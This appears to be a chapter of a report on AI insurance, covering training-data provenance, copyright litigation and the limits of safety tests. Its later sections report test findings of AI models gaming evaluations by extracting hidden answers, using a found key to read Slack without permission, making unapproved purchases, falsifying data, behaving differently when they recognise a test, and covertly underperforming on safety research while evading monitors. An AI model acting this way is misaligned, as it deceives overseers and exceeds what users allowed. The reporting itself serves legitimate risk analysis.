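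An AAA rating on such a CDO could be reasonable if the loans behind it were unlikely to go bad together. In a simplified CDO made from 100 BBB tranches, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, investors in the top layer lose money only if more than 20 tranches fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. But if all 100 tranches depend on American house prices, and either all survive or all fail, the chance is 5%, or 1 in 20. An agency with excellent information about each tranche could therefore still be disastrously wrong about the whole CDO.

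Credit rating agencies underestimated the risk of mortgage-related securities. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year, the Commission found. A downgrade doesn't mean a default, and some investors got their money back, but an AAA rating is supposed to survive a bad year or two.

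The New York Times (2008) traced one of these securities, GSAMP 2006-S5, which Goldman Sachs put together in summer 2006. It contained $338 million of second mortgages to people with poor credit. Its safest tranche received an AAA rating on August 17, 2006. Moody's cut the rating to Baa, its lowest investment grade, on August 16, 2007, and to junk that December.

The ratings also worsened losses for people who had never bought the securities. When the agencies downgraded many of the securities in July 2007, investors who had relied on the ratings no longer knew what their holdings were worth. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate panel called the downgrades perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that banks could not have sold the securities without the agencies' approval.

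### Was the conflict of interest to blame?

HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* quotes Standard & Poor's reply that its downgrades reflected the fall in credit quality but did not cause it, and that many others had also failed to foresee the housing crash. The company is right that a downgrade only records a loss that has already become likely. The mistake was the original rating. Its second point is less convincing, because the agencies kept giving mortgage securities top ratings for months after the housing market began to collapse.

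Former employees of Moody's offered a better defence. Witt (2010) told the commission that a rating is a tool for organising risk and that investors should never rely on it alone. This was good advice for investors free to ignore ratings, but the rules encouraged many investors to treat an AAA rating as sufficient. Witt also acknowledged a "glaring conflict of interest" in the agencies' business.

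Froeba (2010), who had led the Moody's team that rated packages of corporate loans, testified that most of these had remained stable through the crisis. Froeba had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point matters because issuers paid for those ratings too. The conflict of interest therefore can't explain the mortgage failures by itself. The agencies also had poor models of what would happen if house prices fell nationwide. The conflict probably made those models harder to correct, because an agency that adopted a stricter one would have lost business to its competitors.

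The government could not easily correct the credit rating agencies either. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises them, but a law barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings or the methods behind them. Meanwhile, other rules required investors to act on those ratings.

### Three faults

Better inspection would probably have prevented Travelers' mistake. The insurer had money at stake and had asked a sensible question, but it did not verify the answer. An engineer with access to ICS's network could have tested whether an administrator could log in with only a password.

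HIH had far more money at stake than Travelers and received regular reports, but they came from the company that had arranged the deal. HIH needed its own expert, whose pay did not depend on whether the films went ahead. The prospect of paying a claim does not make an insurer careful if it believes someone else has already checked the risk.

More inspection would have helped less with mortgage securities, because the rating agencies had already examined them. Issuers chose and paid the agencies, and could take their next deal to a competitor. A company that pays for its own AI safety certificate creates the same conflict of interest.

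A film's E&O underwriter faces a milder version of all three problems, because the producer supplies most of the answers and also chooses and pays the lawyer. But the insurer must pay if the lawyer is wrong, and it can refuse opinions from lawyers it does not trust, as Media/Professional Insurance did with its approved list.

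## Can the origin of an AI model's training data be cleared?

An underwriter insuring an AI model against copyright claims would want to know where its training data came from. A developer can document the data source by source, but it can't clear every work in a very large dataset the way a producer clears every item in a film. Film producers already face a smaller version of this problem when they use *generative AI* (software that produces new text, images, sound or video), because they rarely know what its developer trained it on.

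### Generative AI in films

Netflix said in July 2026 that about 300 of its titles had used generative AI so far that year, mostly in post-production, according to Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*. Netflix expects its production partners to disclose any intended use. Its guidance, which TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes at length, asks them to confirm five things:

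- The output does not copy recognisable features of someone else's work.
- The tool does not store the production's material or train on it.
- The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and will not be in the finished production.
- The tool does not replace performances or union work, or create new ones, without consent.

A producer who can say yes to all five may only need to tell Netflix about the AI use. Brainstorming with AI is generally acceptable, according to ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*. But the producer needs written approval for AI material in the finished production, and for any use of a performer's likeness, personal data or someone else's intellectual property. Netflix's examples include generating a second killer doll for *Squid Game* and asking a tool for a character with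 Meryl Streep's nose. Netflix wants early notice of anything AI-generated on screen, even in the background, according to TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators*.

The copyright litigator Mark Lezama warned that the guidance would work only if Netflix's partners complied, according to Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*. Even if they did, the tool's training data would go unchecked, because none of the five questions covers it. A producer could truthfully answer yes to all five while using a model trained on pirated films.

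Media insurers have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In Overman's *How AI is Changing the Need for Media Liability Coverage*, a Hiscox underwriter tells clients to put AI content through the same clearance procedures as human work, and an underwriter at Philadelphia Insurance Companies wants them to track how much of their content AI may have generated. One of Philadelphia's application forms includes a question about whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. An E&O underwriter interviewed by Leader's Edge had also begun asking productions whether they used generative AI, but none had yet said yes. If Netflix's figure is typical, some recent applicants should be answering yes.

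In July 2026 the insurer CFC introduced affirmative AI cover in its media policy. Affirmative cover expressly includes a risk, whereas silent cover neither includes nor excludes it. CFC (2026) confirmed that the policy can pay for defamation and copyright claims when AI helped to make the content. By contrast, Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that Berkley has excluded any claim involving AI from E&O policies, although E&O insurance also covers many professions outside the media.

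Using AI can also make it harder to defend against a copyright claim. The claimant has to show that the defendant had access to the work and made something substantially similar. The insurance broker Gallagher points out that using AI could take away the defence of having had no access. A screenwriter accused of copying an obscure novel can normally reply that they never read it, but if they wrote the script with a chatbot, the novelist can argue that the novel was in the chatbot's training data. Only the chatbot's developer has the records to settle that. A media insurer quoted in Insurance Business' *Generative AI opens E&O exposures for media and entertainment firms* hoped to trace a "chain of responsibility" between the original owner and the AI tool, but a film producer could not do that without the developer's help.

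### Material that nobody owns

AI output can weaken a film's chain of title even if nobody sues. American copyright protects only what humans create, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts does not normally give a person enough control over the result to be its author. In 2023 the Office accepted copyright in the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not in its individual images, which the author had made with the image generator Midjourney.

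Suppose a producer uses AI to design the monster in a horror film, then sells a distributor the exclusive rights to the film and its merchandise. The film as a whole still has copyright, because people wrote it, acted in it and edited it. But if no person contributed enough to the monster's design, the design may have no copyright. A toy company could then copy it, even though the producer promised the distributor exclusive rights.

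E&O insurance is poorly suited to this problem because no outsider has rights that the film could violate. An underwriter might therefore accept a monster that the distributor's lawyer would reject. The producer can reduce the problem by having an artist substantially redraw the design and by keeping the drafts as evidence.

### How Anthropic got its books

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors against the maker of the chatbot Claude, produced an unusually detailed public account of how an AI developer acquired its data. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company tried to collect "all the books in the world".

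In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June, he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

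Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, for many millions of dollars. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Engineers chose different sets of books from the resulting library to train different models.

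Alsup applied the fair use test separately to each use of the books. He found that training was fair because it used the books for a very different purpose, to build a model that writes new text. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Alsup said they would have a different case if it had. He found that scanning the printed books was also fair, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed.

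The pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that it needed the copies for training, but Alsup found that it had kept them as a permanent, general-purpose library, including books it had decided never to train on. Anthropic could have bought the books it took for free. Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify downloading pirated copies of books that were on sale, even if it used them only for training and then deleted them, but he did not need to decide that point.

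Under this ruling, the same novel can be lawful training data if the developer scanned a second-hand paperback, but a liability if the copy came from LibGen. In film clearance, by contrast, a producer who puts a song in a film needs a licence for that use, and it matters much less where they bought the recording. If training needs no licence, an underwriter mainly has to check how the developer obtained its copy.

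Anthropic's behaviour in court shows how hard it could be to clear the origin of training data. The company defended its piracy as necessary for training, but resisted putting on the record which copies it had trained on. It gave the authors who sued it a spreadsheet of what had gone into various models, then took it back. Judge Alsup held the missing information against Anthropic, and an underwriter faced with the same gap could refuse to insure the model.

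### How the settlement came to $1.5 billion

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial over the pirated copies. American law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim *statutory damages*, which a court can award without proof of financial loss. These normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

The final list had 482,460 books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 a book, or about $72 billion at $150,000 a book. The parties agreed on roughly $3,000 a book, four times the usual minimum. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, plus $3,000 for each book beyond 500,000, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*. The list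 stayed below 500,000, so Anthropic owed nothing extra, and the $1.5 billion came to about $3,109 a book before lawyers' fees and other costs.

The list contains far fewer books than the seven million copies that Anthropic downloaded, because some were extra copies of the same book and many other books did not qualify. A book needed a standard identification number, and its owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The amount a developer owes for piracy therefore depends partly on how many owners registered their copyrights in time.

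The settlement covers Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. It does not give the company a licence for future training, and it leaves authors free to sue over anything Claude produces. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files from LibGen and PiLiMi, and stated that neither collection had been in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. According to Alsup's order, the company had trained models on parts of both. The two accounts are consistent if Anthropic never released those models commercially, but an underwriter would need Anthropic's internal records to check this.

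### The law in late 2026

Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges. Two days later another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that AI-written books would hurt their sales. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) compared these decisions with an earlier ruling against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, and concluded that American law had not settled on a single approach.

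Ross Intelligence built a search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross's contractor used thousands of them to write the questions in about 25,000 memos, and Ross trained its tool on the memos. On September 29, 2026, Ross lost again on appeal, in the first American appeals court decision on whether AI training can be fair use, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use because it had a very similar purpose and Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw.

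The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but chatbot developers can argue that it does not apply to them because Ross's tool only found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, still sees the ruling as a threat to those developers, as shown by the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance calls the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) and thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

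Foreign courts also disagree with each other. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable because its models had memorised song lyrics. The same month, the English High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

Licensing could increase the legal risk for developers who rely on fair use. In the original Ross ruling, the trial judge counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against the company, but Alsup thought the authors had no right to control such a market. If other courts follow the Ross judge, Gibson's doctrinal feedback could happen here too, and each licence a cautious developer buys would weaken the next developer's defence.

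### What an underwriter could check

Developers now publish more about their training data than they did when Anthropic was downloading its library, but most of what they publish is too general for underwriters to use.

| Record | What an underwriter could learn | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| European Union training-data summary | The main types of data, the large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites | Individual works, smaller websites and the terms of licences |
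| California AB 2013 statement | The datasets' sources or owners, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them | How the developer obtained each copy |
| Fairly Trained certificate | That an outside organisation accepted the developer's account of its rights | Whether every supplier really held the rights it sold |
| AI vendor's copyright indemnity | Who will pay if someone sues a customer, and on what conditions | What is in the training data |

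The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, issued in July 2025, a large developer lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. The developer must also explain how it respects opt-outs, since European law lets copyright owners refuse commercial data mining of their work. An underwriter could search the list for pirate sites and publishers known to sue.

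California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to provide a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, including whether the datasets contain copyrighted material and whether they were purchased or licensed. Copyright protects most writing automatically, so a model trained on the web has almost always been trained on copyrighted material, and an underwriter learns very little from that disclosure. The disclosure about purchases and licences is more useful because the underwriter can ask to see the contracts.

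Developers write both statements themselves. An underwriter who relied on them would repeat Travelers' mistake with ICS, although a false public statement at least gives the insurer grounds to dispute a claim later.

Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024, certifies models whose developers have a right to use all their training data. The developer must own the data or have a licence for it, unless it is in the public domain or under a suitable open licence. The developer must also keep records of the data used to train each model. This certification is the closest existing equivalent to film clearance, but it depends on the developer's honesty because Fairly Trained, much like a film underwriter, reviews a written submission.

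Whether the data's origin can be cleared also depends on the developer's suppliers. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. Data can have rights problems even when the developer has paid for a licence. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as commercially safe because it had trained it largely on its own library of stock images. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were themselves AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney, which artists were suing over its training data. Contributors had uploaded the images to Adobe's library and accepted its terms. Film producers face the same problem when an archive sells them a clip without holding all the rights in it.

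An indemnity from an AI vendor works like a composer's promise to a film producer. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer to defend business customers against some copyright claims, but they attach conditions. Microsoft's customers must leave its content filters on and must not try to produce infringing material. OpenAI's 2023 terms excluded output that the customer had modified or combined with other companies' products or services. That exclusion could be a serious gap for a film producer, who edits almost everything and combines it with other material. Even a generous indemnity provides no information about where the training data came from. A film's underwriter may need to know only that a company with money has agreed to pay. The vendor's own underwriter faces a larger risk, because the vendor has made the same promise to thousands of customers.

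The most useful record would be a private log of every batch of data the developer acquired, listing its source, the date and method of acquisition, the terms, and the models trained on it. Developers treat such details as trade secrets and won't publish them, but they could show them to an underwriter in confidence. Even a crude log would have been enough in Anthropic's case. An underwriter could have found the problem that cost the company $1.5 billion from the names of two pirate libraries, without examining any of the books.

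### One film and two billion web pages

A film might have 30 songs, a dozen clips and a few hundred other items to clear. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web are a standard source of training data, collects more than two billion pages in a typical crawl. If a clerk spent one minute on each page, two billion pages would take 33 million hours, or a year's work for nearly 17,000 people. That would leave no time to find each page's owner or negotiate.

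The Anthropic settlement gives some idea of what finding owners costs. The administrator gathered contact details from more than 170 publishers, authors' organisations, the Copyright Office, Amazon and other sources. It expected to spend about $15 million on all its work, including handling claims, or about $31 a book. The owners of books are relatively easy to find because books have identification numbers and the ones on this list had registered copyrights. At the same rate, two billion web pages would cost $62 billion, although many pages share an owner. Nobody had claimed 41,970 of the listed books by mid-April 2026, after the claims deadline had passed, even though the settlement offered about $3,000 a book.

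A film producer can also fix a mistake late, for example by cutting a song the week before release if its owner refuses permission. A developer can remove a book before training, and Anthropic had the means to do so while cleaning its data. After training, the book's influence is spread across the model's billions of internal numbers, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the book. An underwriter can therefore accept a film producer's promise to finish clearance before the first showing, but would have to check a model's data before training begins.

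For a web-scale dataset, the underwriter could realistically approve sources but not individual works. A developer might show contracts for its licensed data, receipts for its books, and a policy for scraping the web that respects opt-outs. A lawyer's opinion would then have to support fair use for everything unlicensed. This is much riskier than relying on fair use in a documentary, where a court may reject one clip out of ten and accept the rest. If a court decides that a developer's training was not fair use, the developer could lose on every unlicensed work at once. With one million registered works, the usual minimum of $750 per work in statutory damages would come to $750 million. Insurers call many claims arising from one cause a *correlated loss*.

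Small datasets are easier to clear. A company that trains a music generator on 50,000 recordings from a few record labels could clear them much as a film producer does, and an underwriter could read the contracts.

### Would cleaner data make a model safer?

Even fully licensed text can teach a model something dangerous, so a developer that wants a safer model has to select data by its content.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still much more capable at hacking, even without the material. This is probably because hacking draws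 heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

Screening can also miss harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which training data passed a safety screen and still made a model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers did not intend. The test used a small research model and data written for the purpose, so it does not show how often this happens by accident. Even so, an underwriter shouldn't treat a clean screening report as proof that a model is safe.

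Good records would still help a developer investigate a fault. If a model behaves badly and the developer suspects one supplier's data, a log of every batch would show which other models were trained on that data. But the developer would first have to test the model to notice the fault.

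## Can safety tests tell an underwriter enough about a model?

Safety tests can show an underwriter what a model can do and whether it behaves better than the model before it. They can't yet show how often it will cause harm in ordinary use or how much that harm will cost, and an insurer needs both figures to set a premium.

Frontier developers usually publish a model's test results in a document called a *system card* when they release the model. An underwriter could combine the card with reports from outside testers and the developer's internal records to make a safety file, much as a film producer assembles a clearance file.

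### What a safety file contains

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers capability tests, behavioural tests, safeguards and the decision to release the model.

In one capability test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser while experts supervised without helping. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI compares such results with thresholds in its own safety policy, and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High", one level lower, for biology.

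Behavioural tests examine what a model does when it could overstep its instructions. In one set, the models did office work in which they might, for example, buy something the user had not approved. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. When OpenAI added its standard instructions about asking for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so an underwriter can't assume that Astra would make 4.3% of a customer's purchases without approval.

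As safeguards against harm, OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate software that blocks dangerous answers, and reserves the most sensitive help with hacking and biology for users it has vetted. The non-profit SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 83% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and allowed 95% of the harmless ones. Four private companies also looked for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around the safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Another system monitors Astra's actions and can pause a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the system steps in.

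OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation about the safeguards, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient for release. Both used an internal report that OpenAI keeps confidential because some details could help attackers. An underwriter would want to read that report because everyone who made the decision worked for the company selling the model.

Outside evaluators can provide a second opinion. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, timed by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

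| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, partly from other test scores OpenAI had supplied, that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for speeding up AI research.

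METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An underwriter should ask to see the evaluator's original findings as well as the published version.

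### From test scores to a premium

Suppose a bank's chatbot handles one million conversations a year. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, one in 50 of those leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $5,000, the insurer can expect to pay:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $100,000

If only one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, the expected cost is $1,000. Safety tests might help an underwriter estimate the failure rate, but they don't measure how many failures lead to claims or how much a claim costs.

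*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, applies a nine-part test that insurers have long used to decide whether a new risk is insurable. It finds that generative AI clearly fails three parts: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer can find out about the customer. CSIS considers the last the most fundamental problem, because insurers cannot confirm that a customer has the safeguards it claims.

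A capability test is even harder to turn into a loss estimate. Astra's attack on the browser shows that such an attack is possible, but an underwriter would still have to estimate how many criminals will get past the safeguards, whose computers they will attack, and whether the victims could successfully sue OpenAI. Hartford's boiler underwriters had decades of records of defects and explosions, but AI insurers have very little history to compare with a test score.

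Developers often describe the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden misalignment. "Somewhat likely" could reasonably mean 60% or 80%. The safeguards would fail in 40% of such cases on the first reading and 20% on the second, which would halve the expected loss.

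It can also be unclear what result would have changed a developer's decision. Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for its biology tests, which is more useful to an underwriter. But it admits that several of the newest thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

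### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and the model passes all of them. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, or one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

If a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For any large number of tests without a failure, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

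If people use the model ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the developer made 3,000 tests by rewording 30 basic situations 100 times each, a model that passes one version of a situation will probably pass the others. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 10%.

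In its largest test of Astra's behaviour, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to AI models, with simulated tools, and used an automated monitor to look for misconduct. The monitor flagged 34 responses at the second-highest level of severity, which covers actions that a user would strongly object to. In one case, Astra had been asked to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a secret access key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission. At the same rate, ten million tasks would produce about 6,300 flags at that level.

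The monitor flagged nothing at the highest level, where the model is following a broader harmful plan. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such cases is about one in 18,000 tasks, or 550 in ten million. The bound assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that customers use the model as OpenAI's staff do. OpenAI warns that the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it.

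An insurer could tolerate thousands of failures if each cost a few dollars to fix, but it could not safely insure against a $1 billion accident just because a model had passed 3,000 tests. If the chance of such an accident were one in a million per use, the model would almost certainly pass all 3,000. At ten million uses a day, the insurer should still expect ten accidents daily.

### When a good score is misleading

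A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to examine a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that the model was safe. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that the true rate of awareness may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did.

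OpenAI also found that monitors reading Astra's reasoning are less likely to detect misconduct than monitors reading GPT-5.6 Sol's. In June, METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring because OpenAI could detect it, and said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults. An underwriter should not give a discount for Astra's better scores alone, although they don't prove that it is hiding misconduct.

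After tests in which OpenAI told Astra to underperform, it had warned in the system card that it would probably be unable to catch the model reliably if it did so secretly. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra had sometimes done worse work on safety research without saying so. OpenAI compared Astra's results on matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the capability tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

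Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research and found none. It tested only a narrow range of behaviour and warned that it might miss other problems, so its result does not contradict OpenAI's later finding. Most insured businesses will never ask a model to do safety research, but an insurer covering professional mistakes would want to know whether a model might also do worse work on some tax returns or building plans without telling anyone.

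Some scores are misleading because the test has become too easy or the model was trained on the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, even at the lowest reasoning setting tried. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another that it remembered from training, so OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. The test also can't measure whether the next model is more dangerous, because no model can score above 100%.

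### Models that insurers cannot test

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argued in June 2026 that these weaknesses make AI risks hard to price. It objected that current tests were not designed for underwriters and measure performance more than behaviour in real conditions, according to *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026). According to Global Reinsurance, the broker also warned that developers increasingly shape models around the published tests, which inflates scores and makes models harder to tell apart.

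Gallagher Re worried that insurers would be unable to examine the most advanced models, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). It was particularly concerned about Anthropic's Mythos, which was then available only to a vetted group of partners. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* quotes Ed Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced."

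Pocock expected insurers to charge extra for the uncertainty. In the chatbot example, an insurer that can't tell whether the expected loss is $1,000 or $100,000 might charge as if it were close to $100,000. Banks with safe chatbots might then go without insurance. Better testing could reduce this adverse selection.

A restricted model can still be tested independently. A developer can give an evaluator private access, as OpenAI did with METR, and could give an insurer's experts the same access. A restricted model also has fewer users and probably leads to fewer claims. Gallagher Re's argument is strongest when the developer refuses such access, or when the insurer receives only a summary that the developer has approved.

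Gallagher Re also noted that current tests do not measure whether a widely used model could fail for many policyholders at once. If 10,000 insured businesses use the same model and one fault costs each of them $50,000, the insurers owe $500 million. A test that reports only the average failure rate cannot reveal this risk, because the same average could come from scattered small mistakes or from one fault that affects everyone on the same day.

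### After the underwriter approves it

Film underwriters have an easier job because a finished film rarely changes. A producer who adds a new song has to clear it, but the other scenes stay the same. A small change to an AI model can affect its answers on any subject.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It replaced them with version 5.1 on September 1, then with version 5.2 on November 9. A one-year policy bought in June would have covered three versions in its first six months, unless the insurer had limited coverage to the first.

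Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For version 5, Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos and expected Fable's to be similar. That inference is reasonable for the model's own behaviour, but an underwriter would still have to assess the two products separately, because someone trying to misuse Mythos would face weaker safeguards.

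A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model itself. In August, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it continued to block riskier work such as virology. The change may have made the product more useful without making it much less safe. But an underwriter who had approved Fable 5 in June based on its original safeguards would, by the end of the summer, have been insuring a product with much looser biology safeguards.

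The test results can also change. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. The same day, it published results from updated versions of several behaviour tests. In one, which tempts a model to attack computers outside its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempted attacks was 59.6%, up from 55.4% in the original version. Astra's rate was zero in both versions. A week later, OpenAI added information about *dots*, a new product that uses Astra to run agents continuously. An underwriter would therefore need to record the versions of the model, safeguards and test behind each result.

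### What the tests are good for

Tests have led developers to restrict their models. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, it strengthened security around the model, monitored its use inside the company, and paused work that did not comply. At launch, it limited the most sensitive hacking help to vetted users. In one test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of a software attack with the ordinary safeguards, and 92% with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes a similar arrangement, with extra safeguards on Fable that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks.

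The developers made these decisions themselves and could reverse them, but the restrictions show that a bad test result can affect a release. An insurer does not need an exact loss estimate to refuse to cover unrestricted access to a model that can break into well-protected systems.

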